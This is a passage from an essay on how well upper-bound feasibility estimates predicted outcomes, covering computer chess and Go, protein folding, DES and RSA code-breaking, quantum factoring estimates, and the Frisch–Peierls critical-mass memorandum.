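Feng-hsiung Hsu began building Deep Thought as a graduate student and later moved to IBM to work on its successor. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), by Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, forecast how well the new machine would play. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second and played at a level slightly above 2600. The successor would examine a billion per second, more than 1,000 times as many, which was enough to search almost four plies deeper and gain nearly 800 rating points. Hsu and his colleagues expected it to reach a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Garry Kasparov's record, and thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

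The 1995 estimate was more cautious. Kasparov had easily beaten Deep Thought in 1989, when his rating was about 350 points higher. Hsu and colleagues added 200 points because he had studied the machine's games and could exploit its weaknesses. Making up 550 points takes about three plies, so the machine would need

700,000 × 6³ ≈ 150 million positions per second.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, while examining about 200 million positions per second. A version about half as fast had lost to him 4 to 2 the year before. The estimate of 150 million therefore fell between the speeds of the two versions.

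The agreement is partly luck, since six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger, and between the two matches IBM had also improved the way Deep Blue scored positions. Still, the 1995 forecast was closer than the 1990 one. At 200 million positions per second, the 1990 calculation implies a score of about 5.2 points out of 6 for Deep Blue, and the 1995 calculation implies 3.7, while the actual score was 3.5. Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the adjustment for Kasparov's preparation.

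The 1990 date was five years too early, mainly because building the machine took longer than Hsu's team expected. The new chip alone took over three years to design, compared with six months for the earlier one. Even so, the forecast was much better than those made without measurements. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted a computer champion within ten years, but it took forty. In January 1988 Kasparov said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought did so ten months later.

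The margin in chess was close to 1 because the first machine to succeed used brute force. Deep Blue needed slightly more speed than the 1995 estimate and a fifth of the speed in the 1990 plan.

Methods that needed less computation came soon afterwards. In November 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik running on a personal computer. It examined only 8 million positions per second, according to Wikipedia, but looked 17 to 18 plies ahead by searching more selectively. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* finds that by 2005 the program Shredder 9 could surpass human players on an ordinary 1.2-gigahertz processor. At 2,500 instructions per position, such a processor would examine about half a million positions per second, 400 times fewer than Deep Blue.

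Better software could therefore have beaten Kasparov on much slower hardware. IBM beat him before anyone had written that software because it could pay for hundreds of specialized chips.

### Hsu's forecast for Go

After Deep Blue's win, many people pointed to Go as a game that brute force could not master. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. In 2007 the best programs still could not beat good amateurs, but Hsu predicted in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that a machine built on Deep Blue's principles could reach world-champion level within ten years.

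Go has about 200 possible moves at each turn, so a full search grows much faster than in chess. Hsu proposed limiting this growth with a second kind of pruning, in which the program skips a turn for the player who seems to be ahead. If that player is still clearly ahead after a shallower search, the program stops examining the line. In chess, this seemed to reduce the number of moves to search at each turn to about the fourth root of the number available. The table applies these rules to a search of 12 plies, the depth that Deep Blue typically reached.

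| Method | Positions in chess (38 moves per turn) | Positions in Go (200 moves per turn) |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Alpha-beta pruning | 3 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Both kinds of pruning | 5 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10⁶ |

With both kinds of pruning, a 12-ply search in Go would take fewer positions than Deep Blue's search had taken in chess.

Scoring the final positions was harder. A chess program can count pieces, but a Go program has to work out which groups of stones the opponent could capture. Hsu estimated that this would require examining between 1,000 and a million further positions for each group. A typical board has more than ten such groups, and they can affect one another, so the number of positions a naive program has to examine might be the product of the numbers for each group. He hoped to avoid this by storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until a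 nearby move changed it.

If that worked, the machine would need at most about a million times Deep Blue's speed. Hsu expected a factor of 100 from a single modern chip that did the work of all of Deep Blue, another 100 from using 480 such chips, and another 100 from ten more years of progress in chip-making. The machine would then search more than 10¹⁴ positions per second. His gut feeling was that 10¹² would be enough.

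### AlphaGo's different route

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none, which Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes as the first time a program had beaten a professional. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, four games to one. Hsu's ten-year forecast ran to 2017. It was closer than that of the leading Go programmer Rémi Coulom, who guessed in 2014 that it would take perhaps another ten years.

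No one had built Hsu's machine. Go programs had instead improved by playing out thousands of random games from a position and favoring the moves that won most often, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In August 2009 one such program, Fuego, beat the top professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small board of 81 points. Its developers write in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that it knew only the basic rules. The best programs were still well below professional level on the full board.

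AlphaGo added two neural networks to this kind of search, one to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win. DeepMind trained them on about 30 million positions from human games and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. According to Silver (2016), the networks played as well without looking ahead at all as the best programs that simulated thousands of random games.

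AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, so probably no more than 100,000 per second. That is about a billion times fewer than Hsu planned for. But judging a position with one of these networks took about 3 × 10⁹ operations, whereas a chess program needed only a few thousand instructions. The margin is therefore better measured in operations than in positions.

If Hsu's machine needed 2,500 instructions per position, as in chess, his full design would have performed the equivalent of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. AlphaGo used 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. At about 5 × 10¹² operations per second each, they could perform roughly 10¹⁵ in total. Hsu's full design would therefore have had about 250 times AlphaGo's computing power, but a machine matching his gut feeling of 10¹² positions per second would have had only 2.5 times as much.

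Training does not change this much. DeepMind trained the networks on 50 graphics chips for about 29 days, which at the same speed is at most about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Hsu's full machine would have performed that many in about 40 minutes.

### Does Hsu's forecast count as a success?

Hsu's date was right, but AlphaGo did not test his method. It might have failed because stored results went out of date too often to be useful, or because pruning that worked in chess discarded good moves in Go. No major project was trying to build his machine, so if learned networks had arrived five years later, the deadline would probably have passed without a machine winning, even if his arithmetic was correct.

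The forecast still deserves some credit as an upper bound, because Hsu was right that the problem could be solved with a feasible amount of computation. He also explained why the size of the game tree, which critics thought computers could not overcome, was less of an obstacle than it looked.

Yudkowsky uses Go to dispute a different part of such forecasts, Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. He argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that if this were right, a program built with 2006 technology should be able to play Go at a professional level using only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo. He finds that implausible.

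No one has run this test, but he was probably right. In DeepMind's own tournament, the single-machine version of AlphaGo rated nearly 1,000 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest of the other programs. Sixteen times the speed is four doublings, which would have gained Crazy Stone only 400 points even at 100 points per doubling, and Crazy Stone was already much better than any program from 2006. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because AlphaGo also had eight graphics chips that Crazy Stone could not use.

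It is unclear what "the technology of 2006" includes. Researchers already had neural networks suited to images, had trained a strong backgammon program through self-play, and were publishing the first versions of Monte Carlo tree search that year. Someone who knew AlphaGo's design might have been able to build it from these parts, but this would not be a fair use of 2006 technology, because much of what researchers learned over the next decade was how to combine them.

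If the test fails, that counts against Cotra's growth rate more than against upper bounds. At the threefold yearly gain that Epoch researchers later estimated for language models, ten years of progress is equivalent to having about 59,000 times as much computing power. It is much less obvious that 2006 methods would fail with 59,000 times AlphaGo's computing power, and Hsu's 2007 design needed only about 250 times AlphaGo's.

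Yudkowsky's test is more damaging if no amount of extra computing power would have been enough in practice. In that case, a forecaster in 2006 who extrapolated from existing programs would have had no upper bound. Hsu's argument partly avoids this problem because it describes a particular machine, but that machine's success still depended on techniques that no one had shown to work in Go.

### Simulating protein folding

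Hsu's article also mentions protein folding as a problem people were attacking by brute force. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In principle, a computer could find the shape by simulating the forces on every atom as the chain folds.

In December 1999 IBM announced a $100 million project to build Blue Gene, a computer for simulating protein folding. It was to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second within about five years. In 2001 IBM's researchers published an estimate of the work needed to simulate one small protein folding in water.

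| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time the protein takes to fold | 10⁻⁴ seconds |
| Length of each simulated step | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| Number of steps | 10¹¹ |
| Atoms, including the surrounding water | 32,000 |
| Pairs of atoms that exert forces on each other | 10⁹ |
| Instructions per pair | 1,000 |
| Total instructions | 10²³ |

At 10¹⁵ instructions per second, this would take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, for a single protein. No computer reached that speed until 2008.

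That same year D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, completed Anton, a computer that could only simulate molecules. In a day, it could simulate roughly 16 microseconds of the motion of a protein and its surrounding water, about 24,000 atoms. At that rate, the 100 microseconds in IBM's estimate would take about six days, 1/180 of the time IBM had calculated for its much more general machine. Anton's chips had the force calculations built into their circuits. Its programmers also handled distant atoms together instead of computing the force between every pair of atoms.

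In 2011 the laboratory reported that Anton had folded 12 small proteins. For eight of them, the simulated shape was within 2 ångströms of the measured one, a little more than the width of a carbon atom. So simulation works, at least for proteins like these, and IBM's estimate was a sound upper bound for them.

But these proteins had only 10 to 80 amino acids, whereas typical proteins have several hundred. The laboratory had also chosen proteins that fold unusually fast, while many others take a second or more. Simulating one second on Anton would take about 170 years, even if the protein were no larger. Errors in the formulas for the forces would also have more time to accumulate.

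### AlphaFold's shortcut

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It is a neural network trained on proteins whose shapes scientists had measured. It also compares the protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so these comparisons give clues about which parts of the chain end up close together.

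In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which researchers predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error for the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. For many proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

DeepMind trained the network on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Running at full speed for that long, the cores would have performed 7 × 10²¹ operations, so the training took less than a tenth of the computation that IBM had estimated for simulating one protein. Renting the chips at Google's public price would have cost about $34,000, not counting salaries or the failed experiments that led to the final design.

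The margin was therefore at least a factor of 14 for the first protein, even if all the training computation is counted toward it, and far larger for each protein after that. The trained network predicts the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute on one V100 chip. That takes less than 10¹⁶ operations, ten million times fewer than IBM's figure. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Simulating them all at 10²³ operations each would take 2 × 10³¹ operations, about twice a generous estimate of all the computing ever done.

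This comparison applies only to predicting the final shape. IBM's main scientific aim was to understand how proteins fold, and AlphaFold does not show the path a chain takes, how long folding takes, or why a chain sometimes folds wrongly and causes disease. Researchers who study those questions still run simulations. AlphaFold needs much less computation partly because it solves an easier problem, much as a language model can write without simulating a brain.

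It also depended on data that IBM had no reason to include in its estimate. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories around the world had measured over half a century and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive's managers estimate that replacing a typical structure would cost about $100,000, which comes to about $17 billion for the whole set, none of it paid by DeepMind. The total is about 170 times the budget announced for Blue Gene and 500,000 times the cost of renting the chips to train AlphaFold.

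### Where the savings came from

AlphaGo and AlphaFold both replaced a long calculation with patterns learned from examples. Go players had recorded their games and biologists had published protein structures for their own reasons, and both collections happened to be good training data. A forecast that measured difficulty only in computing operations would have left out the effect of this data.

Go programs did not strictly need the human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A computer can generate Go games without limit because the rules determine who won, but someone has to check each new protein shape in a laboratory or run a simulation that takes as much computation as the ones AlphaFold avoids.

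IBM therefore could not have used AlphaFold's method when it made its plan, however much computing power it bought. In 1999 the Protein Data Bank held only about 10,000 structures, and biologists had far fewer protein sequences to compare them with than they do now. AlphaFold's method needs less computation than simulation, but unlike simulation it depends on a large archive of examples, which took two more decades of laboratory work to build. Brute force may have been the best plan whose cost anyone could estimate in 1999.

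## Breaking codes by trying keys, factoring and quantum computers

Cryptographers publish estimates of the resources needed to break a code long before anyone has those resources, because the code's users need to know how long it will stay safe. Each published attack is an upper-bound construction, and several of the estimates are now old enough to compare with what happened. Their margins range from 1 to more than 10¹⁸.

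### Trying every DES key

In November 1977, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a code developed at IBM. DES scrambles a message with a secret 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible keys. An attacker who has an encrypted message and knows part of the original can try keys until one reproduces that part.

In June 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a design for a machine that would try them all. It had a million chips, each testing a million keys per second, so a complete search would take

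2⁵⁶ / 10¹² ≈ 72,000 seconds,

or 20 hours, and an average search would take half that. They put the price at $20 million.

Diffie and Hellman had been making this argument since the draft standard appeared in 1975. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the government held two public workshops on the proposal in 1976, and the National Bureau of Standards asked one of them to consider whether anyone could build a machine to search for DES keys. Participants expected the number of logic gates on a chip to grow from 3,000 in 1975 to 250,000 in 1981. They still thought such a machine was unlikely before about 1990, and the bureau kept the 56-bit key.

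In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine of this kind in less than a year for under $250,000. In July it found a key after 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys per second. That was lucky, because it had tested only a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would take 4.5 days, according to Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998).

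The table compares the machine with the 1977 design and two later designs that nobody is known to have built. The last column is the price divided by the speed, not adjusted for inflation.

| Machine | Price | Keys per second | Average search | Price per million keys per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | $20 million | 10¹² | 10 hours | $20 |
| Design from the mid-1980s | $1 million | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 weeks | $34 |
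| Design from 1993 | $1 million | 3 × 10¹² | 3.5 hours | $0.35 |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | $250,000 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 days | $2.70 |

EFF's machine cost an eightieth of the 1977 design's price and was about an eleventh as fast, so speed per dollar had risen only about sevenfold. Chips had improved much more, since each of EFF's roughly 1,800 chips tested some 50 million keys per second, 50 times as many as a chip in the 1977 design. But most of EFF's budget paid for one-time design work, as Rambus notes, and a larger machine would have spread that cost over more chips.

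The 1977 estimate of $20 million was probably also too low. In 1981 Diffie raised the estimate to $50 million for a two-day search, and the mid-1980s design cost more per unit of speed than the original. The $20 million figure was therefore not a safe upper bound on what a machine would have cost in 1977, although it was close enough to show that DES was vulnerable.

The margin was 1, measured in keys tried, because trying keys remained the practical method. Cryptographers found attacks on DES that needed far fewer operations, but these required about 2⁴⁷ blocks of known text encrypted with the same key. At eight bytes a block, that is more than 1,000 terabytes, which an attacker would be very unlikely to collect.

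The design gave a good idea of the cost but not of the date. Volunteers had already found DES keys in two contests by sharing the work among ordinary computers over the internet, but the first success came in 1997, twenty years after the design. Nobody outside government had both $20 million and a reason to spend it on reading other people's messages. It is not publicly known whether an intelligence agency built a machine earlier. In June 1998, a few weeks before EFF's announcement, Dr. Dobb's Journal complained that US officials were still denying that such machines were possible.

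### Rivest's 40 quadrillion years

RSA, a code that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, depends instead on the difficulty of factoring. A public key includes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. According to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, the magazine printed an encrypted message in 1977 with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. The inventors offered $100 for the solution, and Rivest estimated that finding it would take 40 quadrillion years.

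In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe how they factored the number in April 1994 and try to reconstruct Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years. Rivest had considered a slightly smaller number, of 125 digits. He imagined a machine that could multiply two such numbers and find the remainder after dividing by a third in a billionth of a second. In 40 quadrillion years it would do this 1.3 × 10³³ times. But the fastest method with a published running time, Pollard's rho, needed at most 1.3 × 10³² multiplications. Rivest may therefore have miscounted the zeros, in which case the answer should have been four quadrillion years.

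Atkins and colleagues used a newer method, the quadratic sieve. About 600 volunteers ran it on more than 1,600 computers for just under 220 days. The computation took between 4,000 and 6,000 MIPS-years, where one MIPS-year is a year of work by a computer running a million instructions per second. Rivest's imaginary machine would have run about three trillion instructions per second, so it could have finished in less than a day.

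| Machine | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's imaginary machine | Rivest's published estimate | 40 quadrillion years |
| Rivest's imaginary machine | Rho method, with the zero corrected | 4 quadrillion years |
| Rivest's imaginary machine | Quadratic sieve | 0.6 days |
| The volunteers' computers, 1994 | Quadratic sieve | About 220 days |

Better algorithms therefore reduced the work by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁸. Hardware explains none of the gap between the estimate and the outcome, because the volunteers' computers were together several hundred times slower than the machine Rivest had assumed. Hardware did affect the date, however, because a large minicomputer of 1977, running about a million instructions per second, would have needed roughly 5,000 years to do the same job.

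Most of the improvement came almost at once. In 1978 the inventors of RSA published a running time for another method, Richard Schroeppel's linear sieve. For a number n, the formula is

exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)) operations,

which gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ for RSA-129. That is about two quadrillion times fewer than Rivest's figure. The comparison is rough, because the formula omits terms that matter for numbers of this size and its operations differ from Rivest's multiplications. Even so, Rivest's estimate mostly measured how weak the first method was.

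The same formula accurately predicts how much longer a program will take on a slightly larger number. Scaling up from a 120-digit number that had taken 825 MIPS-years to factor gave a prediction of 4,200 MIPS-years for RSA-129, near the low end of the range for what the volunteers used.

Predictions failed again when the algorithm changed. Atkins and colleagues estimated that their program would need between 500,000 and a million MIPS-years to factor a 512-bit (155-digit) number. They warned that a newer method, the number field sieve, might do better, and declined to make a firm prediction. O'Reilly's *The RSA Challenge* dates the first factorization of a 512-bit challenge number to August 1999. It used the number field sieve and took about 8,000 MIPS-years. The estimate was at least 60 times higher.

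### The records of September 2026

The number field sieve is still the best known way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. The public record reached 768 bits in 2009 and 829 bits in 2020, then was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with help from its coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude.

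The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and used otherwise idle machines. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Neither record needed a new factoring algorithm, so the record had stayed at 829 bits partly because too few people were willing to do the programming, which a count of operations doesn't include.

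The 2,048-bit keys in common use are still far too hard to break this way. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack with ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations, or 5 × 10³³. That is 500 times a generous estimate of all the computing ever done.

### What Shor's algorithm needs

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer factor such numbers quickly. It works by finding how often a sequence repeats. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the number 77. The sequence is the remainders left when successive powers of 18 are divided by 77. The remainder first returns to 1 at the 30th power, so the sequence repeats every 30 steps. Halfway through, 18¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 43. The numbers on either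 side of 43 are 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44, which shares the factor 11.

An ordinary computer has no fast way to find the length of the cycle when the number has 600 digits. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values, so it can calculate the remainders for a huge range of powers at once. A final step makes the wrong answers mostly cancel out, so a measurement is likely to reveal the length of the cycle.

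The main obstacle is noise. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes billions of operations, but the designs generally assume that a physical qubit makes an error about once in a thousand. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into each logical qubit, which can detect and correct errors as the calculation runs.

The logical part of the plan is well established. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a computer-checked version, written with help from AI agents, of the attack on RSA-2048. It specifies the chance of success and the number of logical qubits and operations, but leaves out noise. The bound is uncertain because nobody has yet shown that a machine with enough physical qubits can be built and kept running.

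### The falling estimates for RSA-2048

In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues published *Surface codes*, a detailed plan for correcting errors on a flat grid of qubits. Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) lists that plan as needing a billion physical qubits to break RSA-2048. Their own design needed 20 million. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025) reduced the number to about 900,000.

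Gidney's design combines three improvements, the first of which is to the arithmetic. Researchers had widely assumed that calculating with an n-bit number required at least n logical qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher avoided this requirement by working with the remainders after division by many small primes, one prime at a time, and keeping only an approximate running total. Their method used few qubits but about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, the operations that dominate the running time. Gidney reduced the number of gates to 6.5 billion.

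The second improvement stores idle qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 1,352. The third shrinks the parts of the machine that prepare the quantum states used in Toffoli gates.

Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits tenfold again without changing the assumptions about hardware. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) kept the usual error rate but dropped the assumption that only neighboring qubits can be connected. This permits error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, which brings the requirement below 100,000 physical qubits.

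Two other groups published even lower figures in 2026. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose holding atoms in beams of light and moving them during the calculation. Pappalardo and colleagues use cat qubits, superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. The table multiplies the number of qubits by running time to measure the total resources needed.

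| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Surface codes*, 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 1,100 |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6 |
| Gidney, 2025 | 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | 1 month | 3 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 10 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 0.07 |

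From 2012 to 2025, the estimated number of qubits needed fell by a factor of about 1,100, or 1.7-fold a year, under similar assumptions about hardware. If the February 2026 estimate is included, the number fell 10,000-fold in 14 years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Progress since 2019 has been smaller than the drop in qubit count suggests. Qubits multiplied by time fell nearly 190-fold between 2012 and 2019, but only by about a quarter from 2019 to 2025, because Gidney's later design needs 22 times fewer qubits and runs 16 times as long. An attacker would still prefer the later design, because many secrets are worth waiting five days for and the size of the machine is the main obstacle to building it.

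### Which figure to believe

The lowest credible estimate for breaking RSA-2048 is probably just under 100,000 physical qubits. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson calls the work behind it serious and the result entirely plausible, though he had not checked the details.

Google researchers, including Gidney, are more cautious. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out that the design connects each qubit to ten others, compared with four on a simple grid. Nobody has extensively simulated its error-correcting codes or found an efficient way to decode them. A larger machine with simpler connections could therefore be easier to build. Comparing bounds by one number can mislead in general, because that number can fall while the rest of the project gets harder.

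Cain and colleagues describe a smaller version of the atom design with 13,255 qubits, but each Toffoli gate would take about 0.13 seconds on it. At that speed, Gidney's 6.5 billion gates would take about 27 years. The version in the table is much faster because it assumes that more than a thousand gates can run in parallel.

The cat-qubit design is fast and small, but it requires the suppressed kind of error to affect a qubit only about once in a hundred years. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that this is far beyond anything yet measured. They estimate that the machine would need 45,000 qubits if the error occurred about once an hour.

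The estimates may well keep falling. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) reduces the number of Toffoli gates in Gidney's design by another 15%, or by 46% if the machine has more logical qubits.

Published figures may also start to lag behind what researchers know. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues reported that the elliptic curve codes protecting Bitcoin could be broken in minutes with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. They withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers, but released a mathematical proof that they had them. In June another group published a construction for the main step that needs similar resources.

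### Machines and deadlines

According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the largest quantum computers have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and experimenters have demonstrated at most about a hundred logical qubits. Cain and colleagues report that physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but without computing on them.

Google's Sycamore, the best-known machine of 2019, had 53 qubits, and that year's estimate of 20 million needed was about 380,000 times as many. Gidney's estimate of 900,000 is about 760 times as many as the largest machine has in 2026. The gap has therefore shrunk 500-fold in seven years, with larger machines and lower estimates each contributing a factor of about 22. If the estimate of 100,000 qubits is right, the gap is only 85-fold, and lower estimates contributed a factor of 200.

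A forecaster who ignored falling estimates of the qubits required would expect a much later date. If the number of qubits in a machine keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, its average rate from 2019 to 2026, it will reach 900,000 in about 15 years. If the requirement also keeps falling 1.7-fold a year, machines will have enough qubits in about seven years. Neither date is reliable, because a count of qubits doesn't measure their quality, and Gidney doubts that the requirement can keep falling without better hardware.

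Governments are planning the move to codes that resist quantum attacks without a reliable date for when such attacks could succeed against current codes. Gidney and Ekerå offered their estimates partly to help decide when to require this move. In a 2024 draft, the US standards agency NIST proposed discouraging the use of vulnerable codes after 2030 and forbidding it after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also wants organizations to finish the move by 2035, with the most urgent parts done by 2031.

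These deadlines are precautions rather than predictions of when a code-breaking machine will arrive. Gidney supports the American dates because he would rather not have security depend on slow progress, not because he expects a large enough machine by 2030. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later, so a message sent in 2030 that must stay secret for ten years needs a code that will hold until 2040.

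Replacing a code also takes a long time. Diffie, in a foreword for EFF (1998), predicted that people would keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment. Babbush and colleagues add that overestimating how hard an attack is encourages people to put off the change. An upper bound that is far too high is therefore dangerous for a defender.

### Why some bounds fall and others do not

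Trying DES keys got easier mainly through better hardware, because testing a wrong key eliminates only that key. Factoring has mathematical structure that successive methods could exploit. A quantum attack could need fewer resources after improvements to several parts, including the algorithm, the error correction and the layout of the machine.

When a problem has this kind of structure, the first published method is often not the best one, and the computation needed can fall faster than hardware improves. Rivest's estimate fell by most of its original value within about a year. The quantum estimates already reflected long study in 2012, but they have since fallen by three or four orders of magnitude. Cotra's forecast was similarly too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress in AI.

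Even when a problem has structure, its upper bound may not keep falling. Elliptic curves are highly structured, yet the best known attack on them with ordinary computers still takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the key. The past rate of improvement is some evidence that a bound will keep falling, but the bound may already be close to what the best possible method needs.

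## The atomic bomb, the human genome and Mars

Diffie and Hellman knew roughly what a machine for breaking DES would cost, but twenty years passed before anyone publicly built one. Large engineering projects, which often only a government can pay for, can face similar delays. Scientists and engineers argued on paper that an atomic bomb, a complete human genome and a trip to Mars were feasible. Governments paid for the bomb and the genome, but nobody has yet gone to Mars.

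### Bohr's case against the bomb

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. This chain reaction can't sustain itself in a block of natural uranium, because more than 99% of the metal is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits easily.

The physicist Niels Bohr worked out the role of uranium-235 in early 1939. A bomb would need it in nearly pure form, but it is chemically almost identical to the more common uranium-238 and only about 1% lighter. According to the journal Inference, Bohr concluded that nobody could produce a bomb, because separating enough uranium-235 would take the resources of an entire country. When he left the United States for Denmark that year, he did not expect an explosive use of fission any time soon, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

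In a draft letter to Werner Heisenberg, Bohr (1956) recalled having found it obvious that separated uranium would make a bomb. His objection was the cost, which depended on how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and nobody had published a figure for that.

### The Frisch–Peierls estimate

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated the critical mass of uranium-235 in early 1940. A small sphere of uranium-235 can't explode, because too many neutrons escape through its surface before they hit a nucleus. In a larger sphere, a smaller share escape. At the critical radius, fission produces neutrons as fast as they escape, and the mass of a sphere of that radius is the critical mass.

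Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, put the critical radius at 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. That distance depends on how many nuclei the metal contains and on their cross-section, the size of the target that each one presents to a neutron. They assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter, or 3.8 × 10²² nuclei, and a cross-section of 10⁻²³ square centimeters. The average distance is then

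1 / (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm,

which gives a critical radius of 2.1 cm. A sphere that size is about as big as a golf ball and weighs 600 grams. They suggested using about one kilogram for a bomb.

The true critical mass is about 46 kilograms, or 77 times Frisch and Peierls's figure, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Their main mistake was the cross-section. Nobody had measured how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, so they argued from theory that almost every collision would split a nucleus. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls their value a conjecture. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) finds it twenty times larger than the fission cross-section known in 1940. It is about eight times the modern value. The critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so an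 eightfold error by itself would make the mass about 500 times too small.

A second mistake partly canceled the first. Frisch and Peierls ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them. Bouncing keeps neutrons inside the sphere longer, so less uranium is needed. With the correct cross-section and density, their formula would have given roughly 200 kilograms, more than four times the true figure.

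The 600-gram estimate was therefore not a valid upper bound. A project that stopped after collecting a kilogram would have had no bomb. But the conclusion that a bomb was feasible did not depend on the estimate being so low. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, one kilogram would take ten days and 46 kilograms about 15 months, which was still soon enough to matter in a long war.

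The tubes were another mistake, because the method did not work with the uranium gas they had in mind. Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), nevertheless calls their analysis "fundamentally sound". That is fair to their physics but too generous to the memorandum as a plan, which got both the amount of material and the production method wrong.

### Why governments paid for the bomb

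Frisch and Peierls feared that German scientists might have the same idea. According to Reed, their memorandum reached Henry Tizard, who headed a British government committee on air warfare, and Tizard had the physicist George Thomson convene a group to investigate. In 1941 Thomson's group reported that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235. It estimated that a plant making a kilogram a day would cost about £5 million (then $20 million), and thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

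The report strongly influenced the American program, which took longer and cost far more. The Americans spent about $500 million on a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that used the separation method Thomson's group had favored. The whole Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak. The first uranium bomb was ready in the summer of 1945.

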